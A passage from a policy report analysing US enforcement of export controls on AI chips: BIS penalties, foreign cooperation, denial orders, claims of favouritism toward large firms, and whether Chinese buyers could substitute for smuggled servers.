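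BIS also lacks information. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, writes in *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (2025) that intelligence agencies send BIS their findings through one-off emails and calls, often after a violation. He suggests lending BIS about ten analysts who already work on chips and smuggling. The analysts could look for shell companies before servers ship, and the agencies could arrange this without a new law.

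This seems a cheap improvement, especially for licensing, where BIS can refuse an application without proving a crime. Companies might worry that intelligence analysts would see the trade secrets they give BIS, so Chung would deny them access to compliance reports.

Honest sellers also need help understanding the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026) finds that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry. BIS answered 35,516 phone and email inquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before, but this only helps companies that know to ask. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon, a company that sells research on sanctions risks, attributed some recent violations to "ignorance of the law". Many such companies would unknowingly violate a new duty to check buyers unless BIS explained it well.

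### What do violators actually pay?

Kessler told Congress that export penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The 2025 figure combines $108 million in civil penalties with $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. The increase looks so large partly because the 2024 total was low. BIS's 2023 settlement with Seagate alone was $300 million.

A five-year average is a fairer comparison. By September 2026, BIS had issued more than $297 million in fines that year, over three times the average annual total for the past five years. *Media Monitor* (2026) takes these figures from an analysis by Kevin Kurland and Kate Koren for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Penalties have clearly risen, but by much less than Kessler's comparison suggests.

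Most of the money came from very few companies:

- Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million for sending machines to a blacklisted customer through South Korea.
- Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed in July 2025 to a $95 million civil penalty for supplying a Chinese military university. With the criminal case, it faced $140 million in all.
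- Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million over sensors and car software for Huawei.

Applied Materials and Bosch account for about 97% of the 2026 total. In fiscal year 2025, all of BIS's civil fines came from ten settlements with companies, and Cadence's settlement made up 88% of the sum. None of the ten settlements concerned AI accelerators.

BIS rarely fines individuals. It usually bans them from exporting after a court convicts them, and it issued 29 such orders in fiscal year 2025. BIS investigations that year led to the conviction of 65 people and companies, many of whom had smuggled guns. The prison sentences totaled 2,668 months.

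The calculations for smugglers have so far used the maximum fine, normally twice the value of the goods, but actual fines vary widely. The last column below shows how likely a smuggler would have to be to pay each fine for it to cancel out a gain of half the goods' value, as in the example of the 100 servers.

| Company | Value of goods | Civil fine | Fine as a share of value | Chance that cancels the gain |
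|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% | Over 100% |
| Integra Technologies (2024) | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, partly suspended | 49% | Over 100% |
| Andritz (2025) | $3.2 million | $1.6 million | 50% | 100% |
| Cadence (2025) | $45.3 million | $95.3 million | 210% | 24% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | $126 million | $252 million | 200% | 25% |

If it were fined at GlobalFoundries' rate, the reseller that diverted $30 million worth of servers would pay about $900,000 and keep more than $14 million. It should not expect such leniency, since GlobalFoundries reported its own violations and a smuggler would not. BIS has good reason to reward confessions, which bring it cases it might never have found. But a dishonest seller may conclude from the smaller fines that it can afford one.

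BIS also suspends some fines, so the company pays only if it breaks the terms of the settlement. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a suspended penalty of $1.7 million for a California company that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes to two blacklisted Chinese firms. A suspended fine may keep that company careful, but it would add nothing to a whistleblower's award, because awards depend on what the government collects.

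CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that pending legislation could increase fines, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to raise civil penalties in April. Suppose Congress doubled the maximum fine to four times the value of the goods. A 12.5% chance of the maximum would then be enough to deter a seller that could pay it, down from 25%. The change would make no difference to the reseller with only $2 million. BIS could deter large sellers just as well by more often imposing the existing maximum, which it imposed on Applied Materials.

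### What can other governments do?

Malaysian police cannot arrest someone for breaking American export rules. They need an offence under Malaysian law, and the available offences differ from country to country.

Singapore's fraud charges, which carry up to 20 years in prison, apply only if someone lied to a seller. They would not work against a reseller that told the truth when it bought the servers and decided a month later to send them to China.

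Malaysia has had a more direct rule since July 2025. Anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or ships them through it, needs a permit under its Strategic Trade Act and must give 30 days' notice. Sending servers from Johor to Shenzhen without a permit is therefore an offence in Malaysia too. This rule did not yet exist in March 2024, when the official allegedly learned of the EarthMade diversion.

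Taiwan has its own export controls, and its prosecutors have brought charges over the B300 servers sent through Japan. Most of those servers still reached China.

How much these governments help depends partly on what they get in return. Malaysia and Singapore want American data centres, but they also trade heavily with China. In March 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described a plan to include export controls in trade negotiations, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect 'Dramatic Increase' in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). According to BIS's annual report, trade agreements with several countries now require them to align with US controls and coordinate on enforcement. These agreements should make it easier to ask for a search, but local police and customs still have to carry it out.

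Chung thinks some governments would share more through their intelligence services than in public, because open cooperation against China could cost them trade. This intelligence might help BIS refuse a licence or stop a shipment. It would be less useful in court, where prosecutors need evidence they can disclose.

### What can the US do to a firm with no US assets?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut a firm off from American goods by denying its export privileges. The order bars the firm from any transaction under the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS's *Penalties* page warns that nobody else may take part in such an export with it. BIS can issue a temporary order without waiting for a trial. In February 2025 it did so for 180 days against a group that included logistics companies, over goods sent on to Russia with false shipping papers.

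A similar order could badly hurt a data-centre operator that needs more chips next year, or a shipping company that repacks servers in Malaysia and whose other business may largely involve American goods. But a reseller set up for a single deal can ignore such an order.

BIS can also press a company to pay a penalty by making its future export licences depend on payment. Exyte, a German company that builds chip factories, agreed to pay $1.5 million in January 2026 after distributors it did not own passed controlled goods to a blacklisted firm within China. BIS penalised Exyte for "causing" the transfers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026). JD Supra's *BIS Imposes $1.5 Million Penalty on Exyte for Unlicensed In-Country Transfers* adds that BIS made payment a condition of any export licence for the company. A foreign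 firm's need for American goods can therefore serve as a kind of collateral, even if the firm has no money in the United States.

A ban does not recover goods that have already reached the buyer. BIS once ordered the Iranian airline Mahan Air to return Boeing aircraft to the United States, but the airline did not comply, and BIS was still renewing the ban in October 2024. A Chinese buyer that already has its servers would presumably not return them either, though it might struggle to get repairs.

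### Do large companies get off lightly?

In *The Nvidia Case Exposes a Double Standard in U.S. Export Enforcement* (2026), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, retired US special operations officer Joey Gagnard accuses the government of treating companies unequally. The article appeared two days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate.

Some of BIS's record supports the charge. None of the ten companies it fined in fiscal year 2025 lost its right to export, though two received bans that BIS suspended. The convicted defendants it banned, mostly individuals, lost theirs for up to ten years. Bosch became the first company to avoid criminal prosecution under a new Justice Department policy, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*. Bosch had reported its own violations and cooperated, but a company of its size can also afford lawyers to help it do that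 well.

A big server maker may doubt that BIS would ever ban it, because a ban would also hurt others. Chip designers around the world depend on Cadence's software, so banning Cadence would have hurt many honest customers. A ban on Nvidia or Dell would damage the American AI industry that the controls are supposed to protect.

The government replies that it has become much tougher. Kessler told Congress that penalties used to be "anemic" and that too many companies treated them as a cost of doing business. BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million, the most the law allowed, and Cadence pleaded guilty to a crime. These cases are good evidence that big companies don't always escape punishment. But the Applied Materials fine was less than 1% of the company's annual revenue of about $28 billion.

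Prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro but not the company. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the indictment describes insiders who deceived the company's compliance staff. A civil case against the company would be a better test of whether BIS will use its powers against a major seller of AI chips.

Diplomacy can also weaken enforcement. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, which would have made it harder to evade the blacklist through a subsidiary. Less than two months later it suspended the rule for a year during trade talks with China. BIS put no new companies on the list in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Chung sees a lasting conflict inside the Commerce Department, which has to promote American exports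 as well as restrict them.

BIS can, however, point to evidence that it has become stricter. It reports granting 16 new licences to blacklisted companies in the last three quarters of 2025, whereas the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 over its whole term. BIS's November licensing rule also tightened controls substantially.

These pressures matter less when a tool leaves less to officials' discretion. Under the House version of the whistleblower bill, BIS would have to pay informants who qualified, even if their tips embarrassed a large American company. A bond could specify the sum due for each missing chip. But officials would still have to bring the case or claim on the bond, and neither an informant nor a surety can force them to.

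### Would buyers get computing power elsewhere?

If smuggling became harder, Chinese companies could try to rent more chips abroad, buy more H200s legally or use more of Huawei's processors. They could also get more out of the hardware they have. Critics of the controls think these alternatives are good enough to make enforcement nearly pointless.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made this case in *Whack-a-Chip* using Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. The model matched leading open models on several tests, yet Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China without a licence. Tencent used well-known methods to save computing power. It built the model from many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any one piece of text, and did much of the arithmetic with shorter, less precise numbers.

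Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models compete with American ones at a much lower price. It adds that the benefits of AI depend on how widely people use it, and that small models running on ordinary hardware are often enough. On this view, ending all chip smuggling might still not stop China from building good AI.

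That conclusion is probably right, but it doesn't mean smuggled chips are worth little, because more efficient software helps everyone. If a new method cuts the computing power needed to train a model by 90%, a developer with three times as many chips as its rival can still do three times as much. Using AI widely also takes computing power, because every answer has to be computed on a chip. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

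The Tencent example also mainly reflects where the government set the legal limit. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but on 8-bit arithmetic the figure is only about 15%, so Tencent would need six or seven H20s to match one H100. Tencent could buy so many legally because of a weakness in the rule at the time, which better policing of smugglers would not have fixed.

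The case for enforcement is that it raises the cost of smuggled chips and delays their arrival. At a US price of $600,000, a billion dollars buys about 1,670 eight-chip B300 servers. At the $3.4 million that some vendors in Shenzhen were asking in November, it buys about 290. Delay also reduces the use a buyer gets from each server, since one that arrives a year late loses a fifth of a five-year working life.

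How much a drop in smuggling hurts China depends on how many of the lost chips buyers can replace by other means. The 18% loss to China from stopping half of all smuggling, based on Epoch AI's median estimate, assumes that they replace none. The loss would have been 9% if they had replaced half, and less than 4% if they had replaced 80%.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of whether more enforcement is worth the money. BIS wants an extra $179 million a year for its enforcement unit. If that stopped a tenth of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch estimates were smuggled in 2025, each would cost about $3,700 to stop. If buyers replaced 80% of the stopped chips, the cost would be nearly $19,000 for each one China went without, roughly the price of the chip. Even that seems acceptable for a government that thinks these chips threaten its security, though nobody knows whether the money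 would stop a tenth.

None of the substitutes for smuggled chips is perfect. Customers who rent a large number of chips now usually have to use a licensed data centre, whose operator can cut them off at any time. Nobody can cut off a smuggled server in Shenzhen, so moving buyers from smuggled chips to rented ones would give the United States some control. Less smuggling would also increase demand for Huawei's processors. The extra revenue could help Huawei improve them in the long run, but demand probably doesn't limit its output now.

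Legal sales are the largest substitute for smuggling. An H200 counts as about one H100-equivalent, so the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November had nearly as much computing power as everything smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025, on Epoch's median estimate. If Beijing let them in, they would add more computing power than several years of successful enforcement would keep out.
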